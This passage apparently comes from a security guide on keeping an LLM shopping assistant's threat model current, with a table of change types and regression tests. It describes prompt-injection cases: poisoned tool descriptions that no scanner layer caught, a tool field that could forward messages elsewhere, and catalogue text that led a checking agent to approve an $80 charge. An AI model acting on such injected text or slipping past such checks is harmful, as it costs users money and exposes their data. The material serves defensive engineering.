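Some changes invalidate parts of the model without breaking the program. The team can write a test for each kind of change.

| Change | What could go wrong | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Existing sources reach a new sink, and the tool's results may be a new source | Compare the agent's tool list at startup with the list in the threat model, and stop if they differ |
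| A framework upgrade | The library starts saving, joining or returning text differently | Run a fixed conversation with a scripted model and compare every message list with the approved version |
| A changed default | An operation that needed permission now runs without it | Try the forbidden operation on the running program and check that it fails |
| A changed remote tool description | New text enters the context, or an argument gets a new meaning | Compare a hash of the tool's name, description and input format with the approved one at every connection |
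| An edited prompt | A rule that existed only in the prompt disappears | Compare a hash of the prompt with the approved version before release |
| A new writer for an old field | A trusted source becomes tainted | Check the field against the values or authors that the shop expects |

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, even if the edit is harmless, so somebody still has to read the new text and decide whether to approve it.

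One new tool can add many source-sink pairs. After step 8, the support assistant has four sources and three sinks, which makes 12 pairs. A tool that both returns outside text and performs a harmful operation would add one source and one sink, raising the total to 20 pairs. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose regenerating the threat model automatically whenever somebody adds a component, with a review at the team's next session. The shop should hold the release until that review, because the new paths exist as soon as the tool is live.

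Tests for changed defaults should examine the running program, not its configuration file. For example, sending a request without a login would show whether a Langflow server still logs everyone in after an upgrade, which reading the release notes would not.

The shop still needs to check the mail company's tool after hiding its description from the model. If the company adds an optional field that sends copies of each message elsewhere, `email_customer` could start using it without any change to the shop's code. Comparing the tool's text with an approved version is more reliable than scanning it for malicious content. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner with three layers of checks, two of which used a language model. In five runs, no layer detected a poisoned tool description planted in their test system.

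A prompt edit can weaken a security check even when it looks too minor to need a security review. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that a user had asked to buy a camera for no more than $50. A second agent was supposed to warn the user if the proposed spending limit was higher. A release that changed only the second agent's prompt let it accept a higher limit when the surrounding text seemed to justify one. The merchant's catalogue then included a claim that the purchase might require authorisation for up to $80. The second agent gave no warning, the user approved the limit, and the merchant charged $80 with every signature valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend giving prompts version numbers and enforcing such limits in ordinary code.

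A new writer is the hardest change to detect, because it can happen in a system that the assistant's developers don't maintain. For the order status, the program can accept only a fixed list such as "packed", "dispatched" and "delivered". If a courier starts sending free text, the lookup fails and the text doesn't reach the model. Help pages have no such list, so the shop could load only the article text and require a staff account as its recorded author. If the publishing system starts recording visitors' comments under the account of the employee who approved them, the comments will pass the author check, and the team will learn of the change only if the help-centre editor reports it.
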